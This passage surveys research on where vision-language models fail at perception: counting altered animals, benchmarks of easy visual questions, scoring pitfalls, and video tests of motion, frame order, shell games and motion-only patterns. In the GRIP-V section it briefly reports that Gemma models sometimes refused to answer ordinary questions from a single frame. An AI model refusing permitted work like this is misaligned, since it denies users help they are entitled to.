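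This defence works for blurry pictures and small details, but less well for a flag or chessboard drawn by a program, where every line is sharp. The clear pictures in CounterCount gave people enough evidence to overcome the same expectations. The vision encoder of one small open model that Vo and colleagues examined also captured the evidence, since a linear probe on its output distinguished five-legged from four-legged animals 95% of the time. General knowledge cannot explain the errors on the invented grids, where 43% of the five models' answers followed the pattern of the surrounding cells. An expectation formed within a single picture can therefore mislead a model too.

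Ambiguous wording is a weaker explanation for the errors. "How many legs does this animal have?" could be read as a question about the species, but the models did about as badly when told to count the legs (17.65% against 16.45%).

### Newer models on altered pictures

GPT-5's gain over the earlier models came largely from the chess pieces. Some later models have improved much more. *Seed2.0*, a results page from ByteDance's AI research team, Seed, lists scores on Vo and colleagues' test of 77.4% for Seed2.0 Pro, 50.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, 28% for GPT-5.2 and 21.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. ByteDance has an interest in the comparison and took the Gemini figure from a technical report, but its score for GPT-5.2 is close to the 30.72% that Vo and colleagues measured for GPT-5.

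The same page lists BlindTest scores of 97.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.2% for GPT-5.2, far above their scores on altered pictures. Evidently a model can see simple shapes on a white background and still fail to report a fifth leg in an altered picture.

The high scores on altered pictures may partly reflect training on similar ones, because the test has been public since May 2025. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 3B on 9,300 images made from pairs in Vo and colleagues' test, its accuracy on the part they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%.

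ByteDance's comparison predates Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The newest models do well on ordinary counting. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8% and Gemini 4 Neon 92.3% on the *Object Counting Benchmark* from Roboflow, which sells computer-vision tools. But that benchmark doesn't test whether models count correctly when the number differs from the familiar one, so a model could do well on it and still say a five-legged dog has four legs.

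## Question sets that people find easy

A model that fails on a picture of a five-legged dog may still handle ordinary requests. Another way to find a VLM's weaknesses is to test it on questions that people answer correctly with little effort. Four such question sets appeared in 2026: BabyVision in January, PerceptionBench in July, Humanity's Sixth Sense in October and HumanSightBench in November. When each set was released, no model scored above 66% on it.

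### Choosing the questions

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents BabyVision, a set of 388 questions. The team started from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They defined 22 kinds of task, such as solving a maze, matching a figure to its shadow and spotting the odd one out, and chose four or five sample pictures for each. They then searched the web for similar pictures, found about 4,000 candidates and discarded those that depended on reading or cultural knowledge. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each suitable picture, and two experts separately checked that the answer was unambiguous and could be found mainly by looking.

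*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from a team led by ByteDance's Seed group, is larger, with 2,876 questions. One group of annotators wrote the questions, and three other adults answered each one independently, without seeing how models had done. These reviewers had 60 seconds per question and could zoom in on the image but not edit it. The questions required no more than high-school knowledge. A question normally stayed only if all three reviewers gave the same verified answer. If they disagreed because the wording or the picture was unclear, the team rewrote the question once and dropped it if it failed again. If one reviewer had simply made a mistake, the question could stay after another independent check.

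The team also removed questions that could be answered from the text alone, although experiments by Asadi and colleagues suggest that such checks miss some of them. Finally, it removed questions that models already solved reliably.

Su and colleagues don't report a human score for the finished set. Three correct answers show that a question is easy for most people, but not that everyone would get it right. If each reviewer had a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, all three would do so about 73% of the time, so the question would usually stay in the set.

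Su and colleagues describe building PerceptionBench by tracing VLMs' failures on existing benchmarks to particular visual skills, then writing questions to test those skills one at a time. Independent human reviewers checked the questions. This method finds weaknesses efficiently, but low scores partly result from how the questions were chosen, at least for models that resemble the ones whose mistakes the team collected.

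### Scores of models and people

On BabyVision, Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%, each averaged over repeated runs with reasoning at its highest setting. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%.

Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had reached 68.5% on BabyVision by June 2026, according to LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results. Five of BabyVision's creators work at Moonshot AI. Chen and colleagues also built 1,400 training questions by the same procedure as the test, so some of the later gains may come from practice on this kind of puzzle. On HumanSightBench, Kimi K2.6 solved 42.2% of the questions, even though the scoring gave it three chances at each one.

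*PerceptionBench* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on 3,000 questions covering ten abilities, and none scored above 60%. Humanity's Sixth Sense, built by the data company Scale AI and its partner Elorian, has 522 tasks and uses both still images and video. People scored 93.1% on it. On the leaderboard of Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, Gemini 4 Argon is first with 55.4%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 53.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 46.6%. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the top two are effectively level.

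Chen and colleagues also compared models with children, giving a short, 20-question version to groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, who had 45 minutes to complete it. Most models scored below the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. That gap is four questions, and chance alone could move a model's score that far in either direction. All the children came from one school. Adults made mistakes on the full set too, scoring 77.8% on unfolding cubes and 80% on finding two identical pictures among many.

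### Four kinds of failure on BabyVision

Chen and colleagues sort the mistakes into four types and illustrate each with a wrong answer from Gemini 3 Pro.

- Loss of fine detail. The model had to choose the piece that fits a gap in a structure of hexagons. It described each piece in words, as having a shoulder on one side or a narrow neck, and picked the wrong one.
- Losing track of a line. Three tangled lines led from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. The model switched lines at a crossing and so swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core.
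- Failure of spatial imagination. Asked how a block structure looks from one side, the model worked out the height of each column in words and chose a view that the structure couldn't produce.
- Failure to find a visual pattern. In a row of octagons with coloured segments, the model followed the position of one colour and missed how the whole figure changed from step to step.

The team argues that the model fails in all four cases because it reduces the picture to language. That is plausible for the hexagon piece, whose outline is hard to put into words. But the team relies on the model's written reasoning as evidence and chose the four examples by hand.

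The same study contains a rough test of whether language is the main obstacle. For BabyVision-Gen, the researchers turned 280 of the tasks into drawing tasks, so that a model could trace a route or circle a difference on the picture. If language were the main obstacle, drawing should help most with mazes and tangled lines, but none of the three image generators tested solved any maze or line-connecting task. The best generator, Nano Banana Pro, scored 6.7% on visual tracking, where Chen and colleagues report promising gains. Gemini 3 Pro, answering in words, scored 43.4% on the corresponding category of the original test. These results don't refute the explanation, because the generators were different models and drawing a clean line through a maze is hard in itself.

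Results also varied widely within each question type. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% on one group of line-following questions but 13.2% on another, and GPT-5.2 scored 31.6% on that second group. The claim that "VLMs can't follow lines" is therefore too broad even for a single model.

### Which abilities are weakest

HumanSightBench is the most useful of these sets for comparing abilities because it divides its questions into 21 of them. Su and colleagues tested eight models, none of them Claude or Gemini models. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with 65.6%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen-3.8 Max with 63.9% and ByteDance's own Seed-Evolving with 58.4%. The table shows the share of questions that a model answered correctly in at least one of three attempts, for a selection of the abilities.

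| Ability | Questions | GPT-6 Astra (%) | Qwen-3.8 Max (%) | Kimi K2.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid recognition | 81 | 92.6 | 63.0 | 29.6 |
| Shape recognition | 247 | 89.9 | 84.2 | 53.4 |
| Line tracing | 25 | 84.0 | 80.0 | 48.0 |
| Mirror images | 64 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 54.7 |
| Chart recognition | 475 | 78.7 | 67.4 | 39.4 |
| Contour recognition | 61 | 68.9 | 54.1 | 34.4 |
| Colour perception | 156 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 35.3 |
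| Orientation and viewpoint | 108 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 38.9 |
| Character recognition | 484 | 53.9 | 66.9 | 58.7 |
| Text content | 137 | 45.3 | 42.3 | 27.0 |
| Counting | 131 | 27.5 | 22.9 | 13.0 |

GPT-6 Astra's best broad category was fine-grained discrimination, at 83.4%. Earlier models did poorly at this kind of close comparison on BabyVision, where Gemini 3 Pro averaged 46.2% in a category of the same name, though the two sets use different questions and scoring. Line tracing has also improved, but there were only 25 line-tracing questions, and GPT-6 Astra and Qwen-3.8 Max were one question apart.

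Counting was the weakest ability for five of the eight models and the second weakest for the other three. In an earlier round of results, all eight models failed 61.8% of the counting questions in every attempt. In one of the more demanding questions, the viewer has to count the rings that are exactly the same colour as a marked ring. The right answer is 106, and GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. A person would have to count almost two rings a second to finish within the 60-second limit, unless the rings form regular rows that allow multiplication. Su and colleagues' rules exclude questions that need extensive manual counting, so this one is a doubtful example of a question that people find easy.

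Four leading models read the made-up word "cirto" in a speech bubble as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", in every attempt. The language prior caused this error, as it did with the altered logos and flags, and may partly explain why scores for text content are so low. Models identified a panda hidden in zigzag stripes as a cat, a tiger or a fox. When a little fox faced the viewer but looked to the left, all four models said three times each that it was looking at the viewer.

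GPT-6 Astra scored 66.7% on the category that Su and colleagues call semantic recognition, but 156 of the category's 201 questions are about colour, which is a low-level feature. Only ten test basic recognition, and GPT-6 Astra answered nine of them correctly. The category score is therefore weak evidence of whether models can name what they see. Nearly 71% of the questions in the whole set are about text, shapes and charts, so the overall score mostly reflects those. Giving all 21 abilities equal weight would raise GPT-6 Astra's overall score only slightly, from 65.6% to 67.2%.

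### How the scoring changes the numbers

Deleting questions that models already solve lowers models' scores. Suppose a model correctly answers 9,000 of the 10,000 easy questions a team has collected, and the team then deletes 8,000 that all current models solve. The model now gets 1,000 of the remaining 2,000 right, so its score falls from 90% to 50% although the model has not changed.

Deleting the questions that models answer correctly also concentrates mistakes in the answer key. If 100 of the 10,000 questions had a wrong official answer, models would be marked wrong on nearly all of them, so nearly all would stay. They would then make up about 5% of the roughly 2,000 remaining questions, up from 1% of the original set. Careful human review reduces this problem, which is a good reason to have three people answer every question.

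Su and colleagues don't state which models they used to find the solved questions, how reliably a model had to solve a question before they deleted it, or how many they deleted. These details also matter when comparing models. If they screened with GPT-5.6 Sol but not with GPT-6 Astra, the set would contain few questions that GPT-5.6 Sol could answer. The gap between its score of 37.2% and GPT-6 Astra's 65.6% would then exaggerate the progress between them.

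In November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon scored 94.0% on Roboflow's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 93.6%, both with reasoning set to high. On Roboflow's separate counting test, the best models scored above 92%, compared with 27.5% for counting on HumanSightBench. The models Roboflow tested are slightly newer, but a few weeks of progress can hardly explain such a large gap. Most of it must come from differences in the pictures and questions each test contains.

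The use of three attempts works in the opposite direction. HumanSightBench reports pass@3, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in three tries. If a model has the same chance p of being right on each try, and the tries are independent, then:

pass@3 = 1 − (1 − p)³

A model with a 30% chance of being right on each of three independent tries would score 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%, almost exactly GPT-6 Astra's result. But models often repeat their answers, as they did with the fox, and a model that always gives the same answer gains nothing from extra tries. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on a single try must therefore be between 22%, if it got each question counted as solved right only once in three tries, and 65.6%, if it always gave the same answer. The same reasoning gives a range of 9% to 27.5% on counting. BabyVision reports the average over several runs, so its 49.7% can't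 be compared with these scores.

Both sets use a language model to decide whether an answer matches the official one. For BabyVision, Chen and colleagues found that the judge, Qwen3-Max, always agreed with human graders. Su and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 and reported no such check. Under pass@3, a judge that wrongly accepted 2% of incorrect answers would give a model about a 6% chance of credit on a question it failed three times.

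The models on HumanSightBench also received images at different sizes. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 got the original images, while Qwen-3.8 Max and Seed-Evolving got resized ones. This difference could easily account for GPT-6 Astra's 1.7-point lead over Qwen-3.8 Max. The human reviewers could zoom in on the original images. The scores don't show how often a VLM errs in daily use, and Su and colleagues don't offer them for that purpose. The ranking of the abilities is more reliable, because a generous judge or a second and third try would raise scores on most of them, although the deletions may have affected some abilities more than others.

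### Errors of seeing and errors of reasoning

A model can see a picture correctly and still give a wrong answer. HumanSightBench includes a question about how many eggs three trays can hold, which requires working out the capacity as well as looking, and BabyVision has puzzles about folding paper and unfolding cubes. Su and colleagues acknowledge that a failure can also come from misunderstanding the task, faulty reasoning or the answer format.

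One way to separate these causes is to replace the picture with an accurate written description and ask the question again. If the model then answers correctly, its trouble was with the picture. If it still fails, it can't do the reasoning even when given the facts, and it may also have misread the picture. Khemlani and colleagues used this kind of control in their test of left and right, and found that almost all of Llama 3.2's errors on the two-blank question came from using the image.

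*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2026) examines puzzles in the style of ARC, a well-known test in which the solver infers a rule from a few small examples and applies it to a new one. The study compared the usual procedure, in which the model does everything in one step, with a pipeline that handles perception and reasoning separately. The researchers also read the models' written reasoning by hand and traced about 80% of the failures to errors of perception. They conclude that low scores on such puzzles, which many people treat as evidence of poor reasoning, may exaggerate the models' weakness in reasoning. The 80% figure is best treated as a rough proportion because it relies on the models' own accounts of what they did.

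A model can also misread an image and still answer correctly, as Kanade and Ganu found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Su and colleagues show a similar case, in which a model answering a question about a table of mobile phone stations gave the answer marked as correct but pointed to the wrong place in the table as its evidence.

Written descriptions have limits as a control. The writer's choice of what to mention can give away part of the solution. For example, a description of the octagon puzzle that tracked how each segment moves would leave the model little to work out. Descriptions suit coloured grids, because a list of cells and their colours captures everything that matters without pointing to the rule. But no short text conveys the exact outline of each piece in the hexagon puzzle, so a model given one might fail only because the text was incomplete.

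## Experiments on motion and time in video

Any single frame from a video of someone pouring tea is enough to answer many questions about it, such as who is pouring and what colour the pot is. A VLM can therefore score well on questions about video without following motion. To test whether it follows motion, researchers remove the motion, scramble it, or remove all other cues.

### Descriptions of motion that fit a still frame

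A single frame is often enough to find the object that a phrase about movement describes. *PixFoundation 2.0* (Siam, 2025) tests models that receive a video and a phrase such as "the elephant walking to the left" and have to mark the pixels of that animal in every frame. It compares them with a simple system in which Qwen2.5-VL finds the animal in one frame and a separate program, SAM 2, tracks it through the rest of the clip. On a scale of 0 to 100 for how well the marked area matches the correct one, this system scored 52.0 when it used the first frame and 57.4 when it used a frame chosen to fit the phrase. Three models built for this kind of task, VideoGLAMM, RGA and Sa2VA, scored 48.2, 56.1 and 58.9. Only Molmo 2.0, at 70.0, did much better than the single-frame system.

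Qwen2.5-VL received the whole clip when it picked the moment that the phrase describes, so choosing the frame took some knowledge of the video. But that one frame usually contained most of what the system needed. An animal's body shows which way it is heading, and "dog playing with monkey" can be understood without motion if there is only one dog in the scene.

Siam then placed each clip beside a frozen copy of the chosen frame. The correct response is to mark only the moving animal. Molmo 2.0's score fell to 40.5 and Sa2VA's to 28.5. A model that finds the right animal but marks it in both pictures would be expected to lose about half its score, because it marks twice the correct area. Siam's own single-frame system wrongly marked the frozen picture for almost half of the 793 phrases.

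A photograph of an elephant in mid-stride does fit the phrase, so marking it is understandable. A second test reduces this ambiguity. Siam played a clip beside the same clip running backwards, with a phrase that fitted only the backward version, such as "pushing" where the original showed pulling. Molmo 2.0 scored 63.1 on the backward clips alone and 33.1 when the two versions ran side by side. The test was small, with 152 phrases for 28 videos.

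### Three controls

*Watch, Don't Glance* (Hanif, Khan and colleagues, 2026) mentions two earlier attempts to deal with this problem. TempCompass (2024) used conflicting videos to test whether models detect speed and direction, and TOMATO (2025) measured how much models gain from seeing many frames instead of one, and from seeing them in the right order. Researchers now rely on three main controls.

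The simplest experiment is to ask the model the same question with a single frame instead of the whole video. If the score hardly changes, that model did not need the rest of the video. If the score drops, the model was using the other frames, but not necessarily the motion in them, because an earlier frame may show an object that has left the picture by the end.

Testers can shuffle a video's frames to find out whether a model uses the order of events. A drop in the score shows that it does. If the score stays the same, either the questions did not depend on order or the model ignored it. Testers also have to check for clocks and timestamps in the frames, which can reveal the original order.

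Some tests use patterns that are visible only in motion. Each frame looks like random dots, and a shape appears only because its dots move differently from those around it, so a model can identify the shape only by comparing frames. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have received too few frames, the dots may be too fine for the vision encoder, or the training data may have contained nothing similar.

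### GRIP-V and the baseline-adjusted score

Hanif and colleagues' own benchmark, GRIP-V, appeared in November 2026 and uses the first two controls. A program simulates 40 types of scene, including gear trains, jugs pouring into glasses, braided ropes, shell games and chess pieces that move at the same time. It renders each scene as a clip of up to ten seconds and computes the answers from the simulation. Each clip comes with ten multiple-choice questions on five levels: observation (such as how many gears there are), relations, measurement, reasoning over several steps, and counterfactuals (what would have happened if something had been different). The program flags 81.1% of the questions as requiring motion because they ask what happened during the clip, such as the order of events.

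Eleven open-weight models, with between 7 and 180 billion parameters, answered the same 100,000 questions. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B did best, with 55.6%. To judge that figure, one needs to know what a model could score without watching. The correct answers fall on the letters A to D almost equally often overall, but not within every small group of questions. A strategy that always gives the most common letter for that scene type and level would score 28.1%, slightly better than random guessing at 25.6%. Baseline-adjusted accuracy rescales the score so that this blind strategy gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1:

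adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

For Qwen3.6-27B this gives (0.556 − 0.281) / (1 − 0.281) = 0.38, so the model achieves 38% of the possible improvement over blind answering. The weakest model, Reka Edge, answered 31.2% of the questions correctly, for an adjusted score of 0.04. The adjustment makes tests with different formats easier to compare. On yes-or-no questions with a baseline of 50%, an accuracy of 55.6% would give only 0.11.

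Three people answered 7,720 of the questions and got 91.2% right, while Qwen3.6-27B got 61.1% right on the same questions. The paper reports that people took a median of 8.9 seconds to watch a clip and answer ten questions, which is hard to believe because clips last 7.7 seconds on average. The figure may be the time per question. People scored lowest, 68.6%, on a race between objects rolling down ramps, so a few of the questions are hard for people too.

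### What models lose without motion or order

Hanif and colleagues tested five of the models on 10,000 of the questions, showing them only the last frame of each clip. They call the resulting drop in accuracy the motion gain, meaning what a model gains from having the video. The table gives adjusted accuracy in points out of 100.

| Model | Full video | Last frame only | Motion gain |
|---|---|---|---|
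| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 22.3 | 7.6 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.2 | 15.6 | 14.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.9 | 8.8 | 14.1 |
| Molmo2-8B | 26.0 | 19.8 | 6.2 |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 11.8 | 10.2 | 1.7 |

Three of the five models lost 14 to 15 points when given a single frame, and on the questions marked as requiring motion, the two Gemma models scored about the same as when answering without the video. Some of the loss occurred because the Gemma models sometimes refused to answer from a single image, and the scoring counts a refusal as wrong. Molmo2-8B kept three quarters of its adjusted score with one frame, so its score of 26.0 is a poor measure of how well it follows motion.

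In the shuffling test, three models received the same 16 frames of each clip in the right order and in a random order. Shuffling lowered the scores of the two strongest, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Gemma-4-31B, by 10.6 and 10.1 points. Gemma-4-12B, which scored only about 15 points with the full video, lost 1.5. The clips show a running clock, but excluding the questions that refer to it changed the losses only slightly, to 9.9, 8.9 and 1.8 points.

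The stronger models therefore use motion and the order of events, though much of their performance doesn't depend on order. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next kept nearly two thirds of its adjusted score when the frames were scrambled. Accuracy with sixteen ordered frames was within 1.4 points of accuracy with the full video, so two frames per second gave these three models nearly all the information they could use.

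### Counterfactuals and broken rules

All eleven models did best on observation or relations, and nine did worst on counterfactuals. After adjustment, Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL scored 16.0 points on counterfactuals, Qwen3.6-27B 15.4 and Molmo2-8B 13.2. The other eight scored between −1.2 and 6.0, close to the level of blind answering. In one clip, Qwen3.6-27B correctly measured how much liquid had leaked from a cracked glass but failed to determine what the level would have been without the crack.

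Part of this failure probably comes from the test setup. Hanif and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever the software allowed it and limited each reply to 16 tokens, so a model had to name a letter almost at once. A person asked what would happen if a gear turned the other way would work through the chain of gears before answering. The scores show that these models cannot do this in one step. They might do better with reasoning turned on, but nobody has published that comparison for GRIP-V.

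In three of the scene types, some clips contain a single event that breaks the rules, such as a chess piece making an illegal move. The evaluation included 301 questions about whether a clip contained such a violation, and the correct answer was yes for 97 of them. Qwen3.6-27B, Molmo2-8B and Keye-VL-1.5-8B nearly always answered no, and they missed all 25 illegal chess moves. Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next reported violations so often that they were right about only 18.1% and 14.2% of the clips without one.

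Those two models nevertheless had the best results on F1, a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + missed violations)

The best model's F1 was 47.2%. A program that reported a violation every time would score slightly higher, at 2 × 97 / (2 × 97 + 204) = 48.7%.

GRIP-V's results are less useful for ranking the models. Some models received 16 frames per clip, some 32 and some two per second, and the service chose the frames for the hosted models. Gemma-4-31B gave no readable answer to 15.7% of the questions, which lowered its score. Hanif and colleagues tested no Claude, GPT or Gemini model. The clips are clean drawings on plain backgrounds, and most are flat.

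### Camera movement and unexpected order

In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) generated videos in which only the camera moved, and asked whether it panned left or right, tilted up or down, or zoomed in or out. People were right 98% of the time. Eight models scored between 13.7% (GPT-5-nano) and 24.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), where guessing gives 16.7%.

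Four of the models scored below chance, which Sethuraman and colleagues interpret as a sign of a systematic bias towards wrong answers. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 300 clips, which would give each score a margin of error of about 4 points, so all four models could be guessing. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B were clearly above chance.

Too few frames can hardly explain this result, because a slow pan shifts the whole scene and is visible from the first and last frames. The encoder may explain it better. The team trained a linear probe to identify the camera's movement from the encoder output of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and it was right 39.3% of the time on a four-way version of the task, where guessing gives 25%. Probes on later parts of the model did no better. Detecting a pan requires comparing the whole picture over time, but this encoder never compares one group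 of frames with another, so the language model has to make all of those comparisons.

Other parts of REVEAL test whether models report what happened or what usually happens. One test uses cooking videos rearranged so that, for example, the cook serves the food before cooking it, and asks about the order. People were right 94.9% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 69.1% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 16.0%. Across these videos and others that were blank or unrelated to the question, 56% to 70% of the models' errors matched the answer that the usual recipe suggests. In a reversed video of a burning candle, the candle grows, but one model described it as melting. This is the same kind of error as counting four legs on a five-legged dog, because the model reports what is usual instead of what is shown.

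The team also inserted anomalies into ordinary videos of people at home. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91.3% of those visible within frames, such as an added object or a change of colour, but only 30.6% of those in time, such as shuffled frames or a cut of several seconds. People detected 93% and 97% respectively. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL detected 56.2% of the anomalies within frames, compared with 19.3% for the 7-billion-parameter version, but both detected only about 3% of those in time. One reason models miss anomalies in time may be that cuts are common in edited videos on the web, so a cut does not stand out as strange.

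### Shell games

In a shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and swaps the cups. The last frame shows only the cups, so a viewer has to follow the right one throughout. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, built VET-Bench from 50 animated shell games and 50 similar games with face-down cards, each with three objects and five swaps. Gemini 3 Pro scored 34%, compared with 33% for guessing. All the other existing models they tested were also near chance.

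When the cups never moved, most models were nearly perfect, but accuracy fell substantially after a single swap and soon reached chance. With only two cups, the models still did no better than chance, although they only needed to know whether the number of swaps was odd or even. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash failed even when nothing moved. They identified the right cup at the start, then described a long series of swaps that never took place. When asked instead which cup held the ball at the start, they were nearly always right.

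This weakness was hidden in an older benchmark, the Perception Test, which uses filmed games. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on its 189 clips with cups. Liu and Lee found that many of these clips had transparent cups or cups that looked different, so a model could find the ball by recognizing its cup. On the 65 clips with three identical cups and at least one swap, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%. In another benchmark, where arrows drawn on the frames mark each swap, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56%, but it stayed near chance on VET-Bench. It could partly track the ball when the swaps were marked, but it could not detect the swaps on its own.

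Each swap in VET-Bench lasts two seconds so that even a model sampling one frame per second gets two frames of it, which Liu and Lee describe as the theoretical minimum. For a video to be unambiguous, they require every object to move less than half the gap between two objects from one frame to the next. A cup that trades places with its neighbour covers about half the gap in one second, which is right at the limit. At that sampling rate, the frames show the cups partway through the exchange, and the model has to infer that they finished it. But Liu and Lee gave each model its highest supported frame rate where they could, so this ambiguity explains at most some of the failures.

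Liu and Lee also prove that finding the ball after a series of swaps is NC¹-complete when there are five or more identical objects. Under a widely held conjecture, a transformer with a fixed number of layers therefore cannot solve the problem for videos of every length unless it writes down intermediate results. The proof does not cover three cups, and it concerns long sequences of swaps, so it cannot explain why models fail after one swap.

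Writing down intermediate results helped in practice. The researchers fine-tuned Molmo2, which already had some skill at tracking objects, to write out the objects' positions over time before answering. Its accuracy on VET-Bench rose above 90%. The frames must therefore have contained enough information for this model to answer most of the questions, at least after training on the same kind of game. Gemini 3 Pro wrote out the swaps one by one but got them wrong, so reasoning in words was not sufficient.

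Hanif and colleagues mention a related benchmark, VSTAT (2026), which has questions about synthetic and real clips that no single frame can answer. GRIP-V also includes shell games, with three to six cups, and the eleven models tested averaged 42.0% on them. That is better than blind answering, but some of the questions are about easier things than the ball's location. Qwen3.6-27B, for instance, correctly counted how often a cup moved but gave the wrong position for it after its first move.

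### Patterns that only motion reveals

*Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduced SpookyBench, a test of 451 videos of black and white speckles. Each video contains a word or an object that is visible only because the speckles in its region drift one way while the rest drift the other way, so it vanishes when the video pauses. Six people identified 98% of the contents. Every model scored 0%, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and so did Qwen3-VL-8B, which came out after the test. The models had to name what they saw, so guessing would also score close to zero.

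The team then calculated the boundaries between the moving regions with a standard method from 2003 and drew them onto the frames. GPT-4o's score rose from 0% to 59.1%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's rose to 51.5%. The original frames therefore contained the motion information, and the models could interpret it once it was drawn as a visible outline, except in the moving scenes, where GPT-4o identified only 3.5%.

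Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the architecture of these models cannot process such information, partly because two open models still scored 0% after training on 400 of the videos. But 400 videos is a small amount of training for an entirely new skill, and the size of the speckles is another possible cause. They are 1 to 3 pixels wide, and the encoder that the AllSpark Team tested lost much of the detail in far coarser patterns. If other encoders behave similarly, every frame reaches the language model as nearly the same grey texture, so it has nothing to compare.

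Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) repeated the idea in *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* with newer models and a better control. They wanted to build a CAPTCHA, a test that tells people from bots on websites. In each three-second clip, dots form four characters, a rotating object, or a person walking or making another movement, hidden among other dots that drift differently. The viewer chooses from six answers. The control version has no background dots but is otherwise identical. The table shows accuracy with and without the background dots for models given ten frames per second and for people, who watched the clips in a browser.

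| Hidden content | GPT-5.4 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 17.0 / 100 | 16.5 / 100 | 18.1 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Rotating object | 18.0 / 72.0 | 21.0 / 76.5 | 19.0 / 77.0 | 100 / 100 |
| Human action | 22.0 / 27.0 | 21.5 / 32.5 | 20.5 / 33.0 | 98.8 / 100 |

Random guessing among the six options would score 16.7%. With the background, all ten models averaged between 17.0% and 20.9%, so at most one or two were slightly better than chance. Without it, every model averaged at least 61.9%. In this control, the remaining dots form readable letters in any single frame, so the models do not need to separate shapes by their motion. The gap is good evidence that the models failed at this separation rather than at reading dots or choosing among six options.

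On human actions, however, the three models were right only about a third of the time or less, even with no distracting dots. People have long been known to recognise an action from about a dozen moving points placed on a person's joints, and the models clearly lack this ability.

Other vision models can share this weakness. In *GenMatter* (2026), people watched dots and judged whether two of them belonged to the same object. A program that groups dots by their shared motion reproduced those judgements, including people's uncertainty on ambiguous displays. FlowSAM, a neural network that separates objects using motion cues, explained only 4% of the variation in people's judgements.

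### How much motion alone can reveal

Research on point tracks shows how much these models could gain from motion. A point track records where one spot, such as a fingertip, is in each frame. In *It's a Matter of Time*, Davison, Hao and Sevilla-Lara (2026) trained a small network called MovT on tracks alone and a nearly identical one on pixels, with the same amount of input. From 32 frames of tracks, MovT recognised 70.0% of the hand gestures in a standard set. It also predicted the stiffness and weight of fabrics from how they moved in the wind. It identified 15.9% of birds from 100 species, about as well as the pixel network. It recognised owls and woodpeckers well, while the pixel network recognised none of them.

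Learning from motion also took less data. Trained on a tenth of the gesture videos, the pixel network lost 56% of its accuracy and MovT lost 23%. A falling cup and a falling book look different but move in much the same way, so a network needs fewer examples to learn what falling is from motion.

"Motion alone" is a slight overstatement. The researchers first found the object with a separate program and placed the points inside its outline. MovT also received each point's average position, and these positions reveal something of the object's shape. Another network, CoTracker3, had already completed the difficult step of finding the tracks in the full video.

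Skackauskas, Hao and Sevilla-Lara (2026), in *The Time Machine*, took the idea further with TIME, a model trained only on simulated tracks of simple objects colliding, equivalent to 140 hours of video. They compared it with V-JEPA 2, a large model trained on about 1.7 million hours of video. On 14 pairs of opposite actions, such as moving something up or down, a simple classifier using TIME's output was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% for V-JEPA 2 and 50% for guessing. In simulated scenes, TIME was better at timing the first collision (75.0% to 58.9%), but V-JEPA 2 was better at counting collisions (77.8% to 61.4%).

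Neither TIME nor MovT is a VLM, and both needed labelled examples of each task, whereas a VLM has to answer a new question from its general training. Still, the results show that about a thousand moving points contain enough information to tell most opposite actions apart. Combining TIME's outputs with those of existing video models also improved on the video models alone. On fine-grained actions such as steps in a bicycle repair, TIME added 10.8 points to V-JEPA 2's accuracy, so V-JEPA 2 had missed some information about motion even after that much training on real video.

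### Whether the motion reaches the model

The main doubt about all these failures is that a model sampling video at a default rate such as Gemini's one frame per second may never have received the motion. Upadhyay and colleagues showed how much frame rate matters by testing three people on SpookyBench at lower rates.

| Frames per second | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (%) | 0 | 12.8 | 59.4 | 95.0 | 95.6 |

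People who watched at the default rate of one frame per second did as badly as the models, so a test of fast motion at that rate doesn't measure a model's perception. Upadhyay and colleagues also ran GPT-4o and three small Qwen models at every rate up to 30 frames per second, and all scored 0%. Zhang and colleagues' test at ten frames per second is less conclusive than it looks, since people at that rate got two fifths of SpookyBench wrong and nobody tested people on the CAPTCHA clips at the same rate as the models.

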